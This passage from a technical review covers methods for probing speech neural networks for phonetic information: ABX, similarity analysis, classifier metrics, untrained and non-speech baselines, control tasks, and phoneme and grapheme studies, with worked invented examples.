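An *ABX test* trains no classifier. It takes two items, A and X, from one category and a third, B, from another, and checks whether X is closer to A than to B. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, give the score for a set C of such triples as

D = (1/|C|) Σ ( 1[d(a, x) < d(b, x)] + ½ · 1[d(a, x) = d(b, x)] )

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually report the error rate, 1 − D, which is 50 per cent at chance. In the standard phoneme test, the items are three-phone sequences that differ only in the middle, such as /bag/ and /beg/. All three items come from one speaker, or X comes from a different speaker than A and B, which tests whether the distinction carries over to a new voice. Scores are averages over contexts, then speakers, then phonemes.

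Two items rarely have the same number of frames. One can average the frames of each item or align the two with *dynamic time warping*, which finds the match with the smallest total distance while allowing either sequence to stretch. The total for matching the sequences up to frame i of one and frame j of the other is the distance between those two frames plus the smallest of the totals at (i−1, j), (i, j−1) and (i−1, j−1).

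Poli and colleagues found that the earlier Libri-Light program cut every item one frame short, so its scores differ slightly from those of their new program. *GSLM2* (2026) uses the new program with cosine distance. For whole words, it reports *mean average precision*. Each recorded word serves in turn as a query, all the others are ranked by their similarity to it, and the score is high if other recordings of the same word come first.

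*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) asks whether pairs of items that are similar in the network are also similar in a linguistic description. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of similarities:

r = corr( sim(hᵢ, hⱼ), sim(yᵢ, yⱼ) ), over pairs i, j

Chrupała and colleagues measured linguistic similarity in two ways. For single frames, it was 1 if both frames had the same phoneme and 0 otherwise. For whole utterances, they divided the number of edits needed to turn one phoneme string into the other by the length of the longer string, then subtracted the result from 1. They used each item in only one pair, so that the pairs were independent.

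The frame-level scores were low even for trained networks. Chrupała and colleagues suspect this is because phone similarity was scored only as same or different, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. With 40 equally frequent phones, only one random pair in 40 matches. If matching pairs are one standard deviation more similar than the rest, the correlation is √(0.025 × 0.975), only about 0.16. Khorrami and Räsänen avoided RSA because their labels were categories, and they consider it better suited to graded descriptions. They also warn that its conclusions can depend on the description chosen.

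A shared cause can also raise an RSA score. In a visually grounded model, two captions may have similar vectors because they describe similar pictures, and similar pictures tend to get similar words. Chrupała and colleagues therefore calculated how much the network's similarities improve a prediction of phoneme-string similarity that already uses the similarity of the pictures:

R²_partial = (e_pictures − e_pictures+network) / e_pictures

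where e is the sum of squared errors. In the upper recurrent layers, the network's similarities still improved the prediction substantially.

### What cosine distance can hide

ABX and RSA often use *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per dimension. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) separates these terms in text models and finds that a few "rogue" dimensions with very large values dominate the sum. The other dimensions may distinguish the categories well and still hardly change the distance.

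Speech networks also have dimensions with much larger values than the rest. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski examined XLSR-53, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025). In layer 10, one dimension had a mean of 86, the next highest mean was 15, and the median was 0.9. Vectors that share a large component point in similar directions whatever the speaker is saying. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports an average similarity of at least 0.2 between random vectors in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the speech recogniser Whisper.

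ABX can still work when average similarity is high, because it depends only on which of two distances is smaller. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues searched 1,000 recorded Spanish sentences for a spoken word, using cosine similarity and time warping. The top result was always the recording that the query came from. The second result contained the word in about 70 per cent of searches with the best layer, compared with 14 per cent with MFCCs, as calculated from their figures. The large dimensions do harm mainly when they vary for reasons unrelated to the category.

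Even without any unusually large dimensions, a distance over the whole vector mixes different kinds of information. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that a single frame carries features of the previous, current and next phone in nearly perpendicular directions. Two frames of the same vowel can therefore be far apart if their neighbouring phones differ. A linear probe can learn to use only the directions for the current phone, but ABX compares whole vectors, which is one reason the standard test keeps the neighbouring phones the same.

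An invented example shows how a linear probe can succeed where ABX fails. Suppose that a layer represents each vowel by two numbers, the first for its identity and the second for pitch. One speaker says /i/ and /u/ once each at high and low pitch:

| Vowel | High pitch | Low pitch |
|---|---|---|
| /i/ | (1, 10) | (1, −10) |
| /u/ | (−1, 10) | (−1, −10) |

A linear probe with weights (1, 0) identifies every vowel, because the first number is positive for /i/ and negative for /u/. For ABX, let X be the high /i/. A must then be the low /i/, which is a Euclidean distance of 20 from X. If B is the high /u/, its distance from X is 2, so the test fails. If B is the low /u/, its distance is about 20.1, so the test just succeeds. The other three choices of X give the same pattern, so the ABX error is 50 per cent, which is chance. Cosine distance gives the same result.

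Dividing each number by its standard deviation turns the 10s into 1s and lowers the error to 25 per cent, with ties counted as half. If we know the pitch of each vowel, we can instead require A and B to have the same pitch, and every triple then succeeds without rescaling. A layer can therefore contain a distinction and still have an ABX error near chance, because something the experimenter did not control may have a larger effect on the distances.

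### Correlations, clusters and single units

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) compares hidden states X with a description Y by finding the weighted sum of each that makes the two correlate best:

(v₁, w₁) = argmax corr(vᵀX, wᵀY)

CCA then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Pasad and colleagues used a version that averages the correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the data. The result lies between 0 and 1. To test for word identity, they represented each of 500 words by a vector with a single 1 and 499 zeros. They chose CCA because it has an exact solution, whereas the many design decisions in training a classifier make its scores hard to interpret.

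CCA still fits weights to the data, so with many dimensions and few examples it can find high correlations by chance. Like logistic regression, it misses non-linear relations. The weighted version can also give a low score to a clear distinction that occupies only a small part of the hidden states.

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) looks for directions v in which the categories are far apart compared with the spread inside each one. It maximises

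vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v

where S_B describes the variation between category averages and S_W the variation within categories. De Heer Kloots and colleagues projected held-out phones, syllables and words onto such directions, then computed a *silhouette score* for each item:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the item's average distance to its own category, and b is its average distance to the nearest other category. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the categories are not separated. They preferred it to classifier accuracy because they were comparing stages of training, and earlier work on text had found such measures more sensitive to small changes. But the silhouette score is higher for compact categories. If the clear and dark versions of English /l/ form two distant groups, /l/ may get a low score even though a classifier labels both groups correctly.

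*Cluster purity* uses the labels only after the vectors are clustered. Khorrami and Räsänen ran k-means with as many clusters as there were phone types, M. They matched the purest cluster to its most common phone, set both aside and repeated until every cluster had a phone. The score is the average share of each cluster that belongs to its assigned phone. It ranges from 1/M for a random mixture to 1 for perfect groups. High purity is strong evidence that the vectors group by phone, because the clustering didn't use the labels. Low purity is harder to interpret, since the vectors may cluster by voice or by broad classes such as vowels.

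*d-prime* measures how well single units of a layer separate two phones i and j:

d′ = (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(½(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation during each phone. Khorrami and Räsänen squared the values, averaged them over all units, took the square root and then averaged over all pairs of phones. This can hide a few highly selective units. If one unit out of 768 has a d′ of 3 for a pair and the rest have 0, the layer's value for that pair is only 0.11. The measure can also miss a distinction spread thinly over many units. Rotating all the vectors together changes d′ but leaves the distances between them, and what a linear probe can separate, exactly as they were.

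No single method covers all these cases. When Chrupała and colleagues classified single frames from recurrent networks, training seemed to make little difference to how well the networks encoded phonology. The difference was clear when they applied methods to whole utterances. They therefore advise against relying on one method, however widely used.

### Scoring a classifier

*Accuracy* is the share of test items that the probe labels correctly, so frequent categories have the most influence. *Class-averaged recall* computes the share for each category separately and then averages over the K categories:

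(1/K) Σₖ (correctly labelled items of category k / all items of category k)

*Macro-F1* also takes account of false alarms. For each category, precision P is the share of the probe's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the category's items that it finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is its average over categories. *Relative error reduction* is the share of a baseline's errors that the probe avoids:

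(e_baseline − e_probe) / e_baseline

The baseline is usually to always give the most common label. A phone probe on the fifth recurrent layer of DeepSpeech2 reached 33.67 per cent accuracy, compared with 7.25 per cent for always answering "s", a relative error reduction of 28 per cent.

In another invented example, a test set has 90 frames of [s] and 10 of [d]. One rule labels every frame [s]. A probe correctly labels 85 of the [s] frames and 8 of the [d] frames.

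| Score | Always "s" | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Class-averaged recall | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Relative error reduction | 0 | 0.30 |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes the two, although only the probe can recognise [d]. The probe's macro-F1 is lower than its class-averaged recall because 5 of the 13 frames it labels [d] are actually [s]. Giving extra weight to rare phones in training, as in Tanibata and colleagues' experiments, encourages such false alarms, so macro-F1 is a sensible choice there. Boundary detection also needs scores that allow for small timing errors.

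All four scores ignore the probe's confidence. Cross-entropy includes it, and subtracting cross-entropy from H(Y) gives the information estimate described earlier. Accuracy limits this estimate only loosely. With 40 equally frequent phones, an accuracy of 80 per cent allows at most about 5.1 bits, but the estimate can fall below zero if the probe gives the correct phone a probability of one in a thousand whenever it is wrong. In the XLS-R experiments, fine-tuning extracted more information than the linear probe from the early layers but had slightly lower accuracy.

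## Baselines and controls

If a phone probe labels 70 per cent of frames correctly, part of that score may come from frequent labels, the sound itself, the network's architecture or the probe. To separate these contributions, researchers rerun the probe with different labels or inputs.

### Frequent labels and shuffled labels

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. Beating it shows that a probe's score doesn't come only from an uneven mix of labels. This baseline is very easy to beat on macro-F1, because it scores zero on every other category. Rahul and colleagues therefore also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels at every layer of Gemma. On voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate during a frame), the simplest baseline scored 0.35, while the shuffled-label probe scored 0.50, which is a better estimate of chance.

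The choice of chance level also matters for phones. The phone probe scored 0.04 on the vectors that enter Gemma's first layer, about fifteen times the score from always guessing the most common label (0.003) but not far above the shuffled-label probe (0.016). At layer 11 the probe scored 0.646, and the choice of chance level makes little difference to that result.

Shuffled labels are a poor measure of a probe's power, because even a probe that memorises every training label will score at chance on new frames. They also miss leakage between training and test data. Shuffling frame by frame gives neighbouring frames unrelated labels, so the probe gains nothing by matching a test frame to its neighbour in the training set. Giving all the frames of one spoken phone the same random label is a better check for leakage, because the probe can then score above chance only if frames of the same phone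 are in both sets.

### The sound and the architecture

Training a probe on MFCCs or log mel features shows how well the probe can do without the network. But an MFCC vector has 39 numbers and describes a short stretch of sound, while a hidden state often has 768 and can draw on the whole recording. The probe may do better on hidden states just because its input is larger and covers more of the recording.

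An untrained copy of the network removes this advantage because it has the same layers, number of dimensions and access to context, but random weights. It still transforms the sound in many arbitrary ways, some of which are useful to a linear probe. Engineers have long used this effect in *reservoir computing*, where they pass a signal through a random recurrent network and train only a simple model on top.

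De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, trained linear probes to tell /l/ from /r/ in several versions of wav2vec 2.0. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The probes reached 62 to 71 per cent on untrained networks and 90 to 99 per cent on trained ones, so the architecture accounted for some of the accuracy above chance, and training added much more.

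The share of a probe's score that an untrained network can also reach varies greatly between labels. Tanibata and colleagues probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 after only 100 training updates, when the networks had learned very little. The table gives F1 scores for the best layer, with a range where the two networks differed.

| Label | After 100 updates | After 650,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Phone boundary | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76–0.79 |
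| Pitch high or low for the speaker | about 0.74 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Position of word stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Phoneme | about 0.18 | 0.76–0.83 |

A probe score of 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of a training effect for boundaries but strong evidence of one for phonemes. This is partly because a probe choosing among 38 phonemes has a much lower chance level than one choosing between two options.

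### Trained against random weights

Chrupała and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of trained and random speech networks. They chose three networks:

- A Transformer recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, with twelve Transformer layers in its encoder. It got 2.6 per cent of words wrong on clean speech.
- A visually grounded model trained on the Flickr captions, with one convolutional and four recurrent layers.
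- A recurrent recogniser trained to transcribe the same captions. Its encoder was nearly the same as the visually grounded model's, except that information flowed only forwards in time. It got 24.4 per cent of words wrong, because the aim was to match the visually grounded model rather than to build a good recogniser.

The two recurrent networks thus differ mainly in their task. The two recognisers share a task but differ in architecture and training data.

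Chrupała and colleagues analysed each network with classifiers and with representational similarity analysis, and applied both methods to single frames and to whole utterances. The frame classifier predicted the phoneme at that moment. The utterance classifier instead predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance:

P(phoneme j occurs | h) = sigmoid( W · Pool(h) + a )ⱼ

Pool(h) combines the hidden states h₁ to h_N of the utterance into one vector. It was either their plain average or a weighted average Σ αₜhₜ, with

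αₜ = exp(w · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(w · hⱼ)

where the analysis learns w from data. This made six set-ups, and Chrupała and colleagues ran each on every layer of the trained network and of a copy with random weights.

For the Transformer, training made a large difference in every set-up except similarity analysis of single frames, where all correlations were low. Phonemes were most decodable shortly before the last layer. Results for the recurrent networks were less consistent. With single frames, the trained and random versions of the visually grounded model scored nearly the same at every layer. With pooled utterances, the trained version scored higher from the first recurrent layer onward, and phonemes were clearest in the third and fourth. The recurrent recogniser showed the same pattern, but its utterance classifiers scored higher. Pooling with learned weights gave more erratic results than plain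 averaging, probably because it is harder to train.

The frame classifier separated trained from random recurrent networks poorly because the random ones did so well. Their scores rose with depth, while those of the random Transformer stayed flat. Chrupała and colleagues attribute this to the way the two architectures connect frames. In a recurrent layer i, the hidden state at time t depends on the layer below at time t and on the same layer one step earlier:

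hₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = f( hₜ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, hₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ )

Each layer therefore recombines the features of the current frame and mixes in some of the recent past. Both can help a linear classifier even if the weights are random, since the sound just before a frame is good evidence about its phoneme. A Transformer layer isn't built to weight nearby frames more heavily, so with random weights it mixes all the frames of the utterance from the first layer on, and further layers add no useful local context.

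Mixing across the whole utterance can still help with a label that never changes within it. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, identified 40 speakers from single frames. In the untrained networks, accuracy rose with depth and exceeded that of the late layers of the trained wav2vec 2.0. They suspect that deeper random layers in effect average the voice over the utterance. Each label needs its own untrained baseline, because with random weights, accuracy can rise with depth for speakers but stay flat for phonemes.

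Pooling reverses the advantage of random recurrent networks because their activations average to near zero over an utterance, leaving little information in the pooled vector. The pooled test is demanding because a phoneme that occurs once, for four frames of a 150-frame utterance, contributes under 3 per cent of the average. To remain detectable, it has to move the hidden states in a consistent direction that the other frames do not cancel, and training evidently produces such directions.

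A linear classifier can multiply small values by large weights, so small values alone would not explain the gap. Similarity analysis with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, also separated trained from random networks after pooling.

In the pooled test, captions of similar pictures may have similar vectors whether or not the network encodes phonemes. R²_partial, described earlier, controls for picture similarity. For example, if the squared error is 100 with the pictures alone and 80 with the network added, R²_partial is 0.20. Chrupała and colleagues found an improvement in the top recurrent layers with this control, so picture similarity cannot fully explain the result. The control does not rule out that the network recognises whole words, which would also make phoneme strings more predictable.

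### How later studies followed the advice

Chrupała and colleagues recommended always running an untrained baseline, using more than one method, and analyzing pooled utterances as well as single frames. Later researchers have often included an untrained baseline, but not always. Martin and colleagues included an untrained HuBERT in 2023. Mohamed and colleagues compared six trained networks with an untrained HuBERT, an untrained recurrent network and log mel features. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema used untrained networks and three methods of analysis.

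The studies from 2026 are less uniform in their baselines. Tanibata and colleagues' checkpoint after 100 updates is a close substitute for an untrained network. Shen and colleagues plotted the results of their phone and speaker probes against a baseline that always predicts the most common label. Rahul and colleagues used the same kind of baseline and a control with shuffled labels, but did not test an untrained Gemma. The vectors entering Gemma's first layer provide an input baseline, since they are only a linear transformation of each 40-millisecond frame. However, they don't show how much layers with random weights would contribute to the rise from 0.04 to 0.646. Chrupała and colleagues' random Transformer produced a flat curve, which suggests that random layers would contribute little, but Gemma has a different design and 48 layers.

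None of these later studies tested for phonemes in vectors pooled over whole utterances. They used single frames or averages within a phone, and randomly initialized recurrent networks had done well on such representations in 2020. The omission matters less for Transformers, because the frame classifier's results already differed between trained and randomly initialized versions.

### Networks trained on other sounds

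Comparing a trained network with an untrained one does not show whether the learning required speech. A network that learns to fill in masked stretches of environmental sound may become good at representing sound in general, which would also make phones easier to decode. A network trained only on non-speech sound controls for this. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) describes an early example, a wav2vec 2.0 trained on recordings from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, after filtering out speech and other human sounds such as laughter and singing.

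De Heer Kloots and Zuidema tested a similar network trained on 600 hours of acoustic scenes. They report 90 to 99 per cent accuracy on /l/ and /r/ for "all trained audio models", which appears to include this one. If so, a network can make the two sounds separable without training on speech. They also synthesised sounds in eleven steps from /l/ to /r/ and placed them after [t] and [s]. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr", so human listeners tend to hear an ambiguous sound as /r/ after [t] and as /l/ after [s]. Speech-trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 had the same bias, but the acoustic-scene network and an untrained one did not, so the bias evidently comes from training on speech.

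De Heer Kloots and colleagues included a non-speech baseline in every analysis of their 2026 study of Dutch. They describe it as a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 100,000 steps on 900 hours of acoustic scenes from AudioSet. The model comes from Orhan, Boubenec and King's *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* (2025), which studied how networks detect patterns in sequences of tones and syllables. In that paper, however, the network for environmental sounds was trained on 622.1 hours of audio, and the 900-hour network was trained on equal parts speech, music and environmental sounds. The 900-hour network would be useless as a non-speech baseline because it was trained partly on speech. The description in the Dutch study otherwise fits the 622-hour network, so the figure of 900 is probably a mistake.

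Even that network was trained on some speech. Orhan and colleagues removed speech and music using AudioSet's labels, which are unreliable, and they report that 9 per cent of speech and 6 per cent of music remained. If these are shares of the training set, the network was trained on about 56 hours of speech. The gap between it and a speech-trained network may therefore understate what training on speech contributes.

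Orhan and colleagues checked what their networks had learned, because a badly trained baseline would be too easy to beat. Networks trained on environmental sounds classified these sounds better than networks trained on speech or music did. A second network with different random starting weights gave consistent results for each type of sound.

The speech-trained Dutch networks generally represented all nine levels of structure better than this baseline. The comparison with wav2vec 2.0 better isolates the effect of the training audio, because HuBERT also differs from the baseline in its training objective. Testing whether Dutch in particular was necessary would take a network trained on another language, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues leave that question open.

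### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Suppose it has to predict parts of speech. It could recognise each word from the hidden state and learn that word's usual tag, even if the network had no representation of grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how easily a probe can do this in text models. They give each word type, such as "cat", one random tag and keep it for every occurrence of the word. The tags are the same 45 as in the real task and about equally frequent. A *control task* thus has structure, because the word determines the tag, and randomness, because the tag has nothing to do with grammar. A probe can learn it only by memorising the tag of each word. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

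selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for the first layer of the text model ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random tags, so most of the extra capacity was useful only for memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most common way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help, whereas a much smaller hidden layer did.

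Selectivity can also change how a model compares with a baseline. A linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors, a difference of only 0.3 points. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied less on word identity in the second layer and more on something that ELMo had learned.

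The same figures show a problem with selectivity. On random tags, the linear probe scored 75.7 per cent on the untrained network, 71.2 on the first layer of ELMo and 65.2 on the second. The probe did not change, so its control score also depends on how easily the hidden states identify words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection. Its own probe scored 74 per cent on random tags and would have counted as unselective, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

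Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for a control task therefore memorises each word's tag and predicts the most common tag for unseen words, which is a poor model of what a tagging probe has to do.

### Control tasks for continuous speech

Frames of speech do not come in types, because no two are identical. If every frame gets its own random label, the control task is the same as shuffling the labels. Rahul and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their shuffled labels, but Hewitt and Liang explicitly distinguish random labels for types from random labels for single examples. *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (2022) infers high selectivity from the gap between its baselines and the layers of trained networks.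 That gap is evidence about the hidden states, but it does not measure how much the probe can memorise.

To design a control task for speech, researchers must first identify the shortcut that the probe might take. For parts of speech, the transcript provides the word types, so Hewitt and Liang's method works unchanged. Alternatively, researchers can test the probe on words that never occur in training, as de Heer Kloots and colleagues did, so that memorising words doesn't help.

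Phone labels are different because the phone is itself the type, so giving each phone a new random name leaves the task exactly as hard as before. Random labels are informative for properties that group phones, such as voicing. A researcher could divide the phones at random into two groups, the same sizes as the voiced and voiceless ones, and train a second probe on that division. Even a linear probe may do well on it, because a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can divide 38 points in general position into any two groups. High accuracy on voicing could therefore mean only that the phones are distinct. If the second probe does clearly worse, that is evidence that the network groups voiced sounds together.

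Context is another possible shortcut, since the hidden state of a vowel may reveal the whole word and a probe could then guess among that word's phones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in text, where the position of a hidden state in a chain of reasoning partly predicted its label. One control gave every position a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. We could adapt the second control to speech by shuffling the phone labels of the frames within each word. A probe that used only the word's identity would do equally well on real and shuffled labels, so any advantage on the real ones would have to come from distinguishing the phones within the word.

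### Reading the baselines together

The figures in this table are invented. They stand for one linear phone probe, trained and tested on the same utterances each time.

| Input to the probe | Frames labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| MFCCs | 50% |
| Hidden states, untrained network | 65% |
| Hidden states, trained network | 80% |

These scores support the claim that training made phones easier for a linear probe to decode. The gain over the untrained network is 15 percentage points, which removes 43 per cent of the probe's errors. A study that compared the trained network only with MFCCs would report a gain of 30 points, half of which random weights already achieve. Training changes all the weights and may replace the random mixing with something else, so the 30 points should not be divided into 15 from the architecture and 15 from learning.

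The table does not support the claim that the network learned phones from speech. If a network trained on environmental sounds scored 78 per cent, training on speech would account for only 2 points. The table also does not show that the trained network contains more information about phones than the recording does, because the scores measure only what this probe can extract. The trained network's score of 80 per cent might also depend partly on recognising words from context, which shuffling labels within words would test.

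## Testing for phonemes

In 2017, Alishahi and colleagues published the first detailed search for phonemes in a visually grounded network. They ran four tests on its layers because any single test might be misleading. The tests show that phonemes can be decoded much more accurately from a trained network than from its input, but they don't establish whether the network represents phonemes or only speech sounds.

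### A network trained on pictures and synthetic speech

The network learned from photographs paired with captions read aloud by a speech synthesiser. At the time, no collection of human-spoken captions was large enough to train it reliably. A synthesiser could also produce controlled test syllables, as long as English spelling could represent them unambiguously. But synthetic speech is easier to process than human speech, so the results do not show how well the network would process speech from many human speakers.

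For the phoneme probe, Alishahi and colleagues took 5,000 utterances from outside the training set and averaged each layer's activations over each phoneme. They trained logistic regression on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. Always guessing the most common phoneme gave an error rate of 89 per cent. The probe's accuracy was roughly 50 per cent on MFCCs and 77.5 per cent on the best layer, which gives these relative error reductions:

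MFCCs: (0.89 − 0.50) / 0.89 ≈ 0.44

best layer: (0.89 − 0.225) / 0.89 ≈ 0.75

Phonemes were easiest to decode from the first two of the five recurrent layers. Accuracy fell in the layers above, but even the fifth did better than MFCCs.

The ABX test used consonant-vowel syllables of American English. In a typical triple, A is "be", B is "me" and X is "my". X shares its consonant with B and nothing with A, so X should be closer to B. The standard test keeps the neighbouring sounds the same, but here the vowel changes. The network succeeds only if the shared /m/ makes "me" and "my" similar despite their different vowels. The table gives the share of the 34,288 triples in which X was closer to B, where chance is 0.50.

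| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Utterance embedding | 0.67 |

The utterance embedding, the single vector that the network compares with the image, did worse than the raw input. The test is hardest when the competing phonemes belong to the same class, such as two vowels or two fricatives. In those cases vowels were the easiest to tell apart, but accuracy on them also fell the most in the higher layers.

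Alishahi and colleagues then examined how the network groups phonemes. They averaged all instances of each phoneme into one vector and built a tree by repeatedly merging the closest groups. They cut the tree into as many groups as there are classes of sound (vowels, approximants, nasals, plosives, fricatives and affricates) and measured how well the groups matched the classes. The match was worse in the convolutional layer than in the MFCCs and improved markedly at the first recurrent layer, although some rounded vowels ended up beside /b/ and /g/. This is weak evidence for phonemes, because sounds of the same class also resemble each other acoustically, and the distances between phonemes in every layer correlated with their distances in the MFCCs.

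The last test used 25 pairs of synonyms. The researchers synthesised each sentence with both words and trained a classifier to tell which one an utterance contained. Both versions describe the same picture, so distinguishing them doesn't help the network in training. The classifier still made few errors on all five recurrent layers, but many more on the utterance embedding. The network therefore retains information about how the words sound until the weighted average over time, which removes much of it. A classifier could tell the synonyms apart by recognising whole words, so the result shows that the network encodes spoken form in general, not necessarily phonemes.

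The study has no untrained baseline, which matters most for the rise from 0.44 to 0.75. When Chrupała and colleagues later classified single frames, a visually grounded network with random weights did nearly as well as a trained one. Averages within a phoneme are similar to single frames, so random recurrent layers might account for much of the rise. The decline above the second layer is better evidence of training, because scores in the random recurrent networks rose with depth. Training seems to make the upper layers encode more about meaning and less about form.

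### Recognisers trained on spelling

DeepSpeech2, the recogniser that Belinkov and Glass probed, showed no comparable gain over its input. Accuracy was higher at the first convolutional layer than on the spectrogram, dropped sharply at the second, rose until the fifth recurrent layer, and then fell again. The lowest layers remained the best source of phonetic information.

Part of the contrast comes from the design of the two studies. DeepSpeech2 receives spectrogram frames of 161 numbers, while the visually grounded network received only 13 MFCCs, so the recogniser's layers were compared against a much stronger baseline. Each of DeepSpeech2's convolutional layers also halves the frame rate, so the second layer produces only one vector every 40 milliseconds. This blurs short phones and leaves the probe with a quarter of the training examples. When Belinkov and Glass ran the same layers without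 skipping frames, the curve was smoother across the recurrent layers, but the drop at the second convolutional layer remained.

A smaller version of the network got 15 per cent of words wrong, compared with 12 per cent for the full network, but phones were easier to decode from it. Phone accuracy at the best recurrent layer was 37.77 per cent in the smaller network and 33.67 per cent in the full one. Belinkov and Glass suggest that the full network's upper layers mainly represent sequences of letters.

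A phoneme probe on such a network may therefore be partly detecting letters. Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained probes for both phonemes and letters. They studied an English recogniser and an Arabic one trained on 700 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts, and used forced alignment to label every frame with a phoneme and a letter. Accuracy rose and fell similarly across the layers for both kinds of label and both languages. Letters were slightly easier to predict, especially near the top. From the second-highest recurrent layer to the highest, phoneme accuracy fell by 6.4 per cent on English TED talks and letter accuracy by 5.1 per cent. In Arabic the falls were 12.9 and 10.6 per cent.

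The upper layers therefore lean slightly towards spelling. Letters and phonemes coincide so often that a probe for one will usually do well on the other. A sharper test would use only frames where the two don't match, such as those for the c in "cougar" and the c in "cell".

### One phone, two phonemes

Phones and phonemes coincide even more often than phonemes and letters. Martin and colleagues therefore built their test around the p of "speak", which lacks the puff of air, or aspiration, of the p in "peak" and so resembles the b of "beak". They trained two linear probes on these sounds:

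| Probe | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | p of "peak" | p of "speak", b of "beak" |
| Phonemic | p of "peak", p of "speak" | b of "beak" |

They did the same for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/, and averaged the results. The recordings came from one speaker reading about 27,000 words and 10,000 invented words one at a time.

A probe could solve the phonemic task without using phoneme information, by putting a sound in group 1 if it is aspirated or follows an [s]. To prevent this, Martin and colleagues added a third group of other sounds that occur between an [s] and a vowel, and required each probe to separate all three groups. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random member of one group gets a higher score for that group than a random member of another. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

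Martin and colleagues compared a HuBERT trained on speech with one trained on other sounds and one with random weights. In the Transformer layers, both trained networks came close to a perfect score on both tasks. The random network did much worse but still beat chance, which they attribute to its high-dimensional architecture. The architecture doesn't explain why the trained networks did better, but the explanation need not involve learning phonemes, since the network trained on non-speech sounds also scored nearly perfectly.

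Scores this high can hide differences between the networks, so Martin and colleagues reduced the hidden states to a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most. To choose the number of components d, they used two tests that a phonological representation should pass (telling consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones) and two that it should fail. The latter asked whether the sound four places before or after a vowel was itself a vowel. They picked the d that maximised

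S(d) = Σ (P₁ + P₂ − N₁ − N₂), summed over layers

where P and N are the scores on the tests to pass and to fail. This left 16 dimensions for the speech-trained and random networks and 8 for the other. The speech-trained network now did best of the three, and from its late convolutional layers to its early Transformer layers it did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one.

The baselines weaken this apparent evidence for phonemes. The random network and the one trained on non-speech sounds also did better on the phonemic task, though neither could have learned English phonemes. Martin and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that this speaker may pronounce the p of "speak" and the b of "beak" less alike than most people do, which would make the phonetic grouping unnaturally hard. They conclude that some confounds probably remain.

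The third group also blocks only the simplest version of the shortcut. Suppose a layer encodes three properties as 1 or 0: aspiration (a), a preceding [s] (s), and whatever sets these stops apart from the third group (q). A linear probe could give each sound a score of 2a + 2s for /p/, 1 for /b/ and 3 − 3q for the third group, then choose the category with the highest score.

| Sound | a | s | q | /p/ | /b/ | Third group |
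|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p of "peak" | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| p of "speak" | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| b of "beak" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | **3** |

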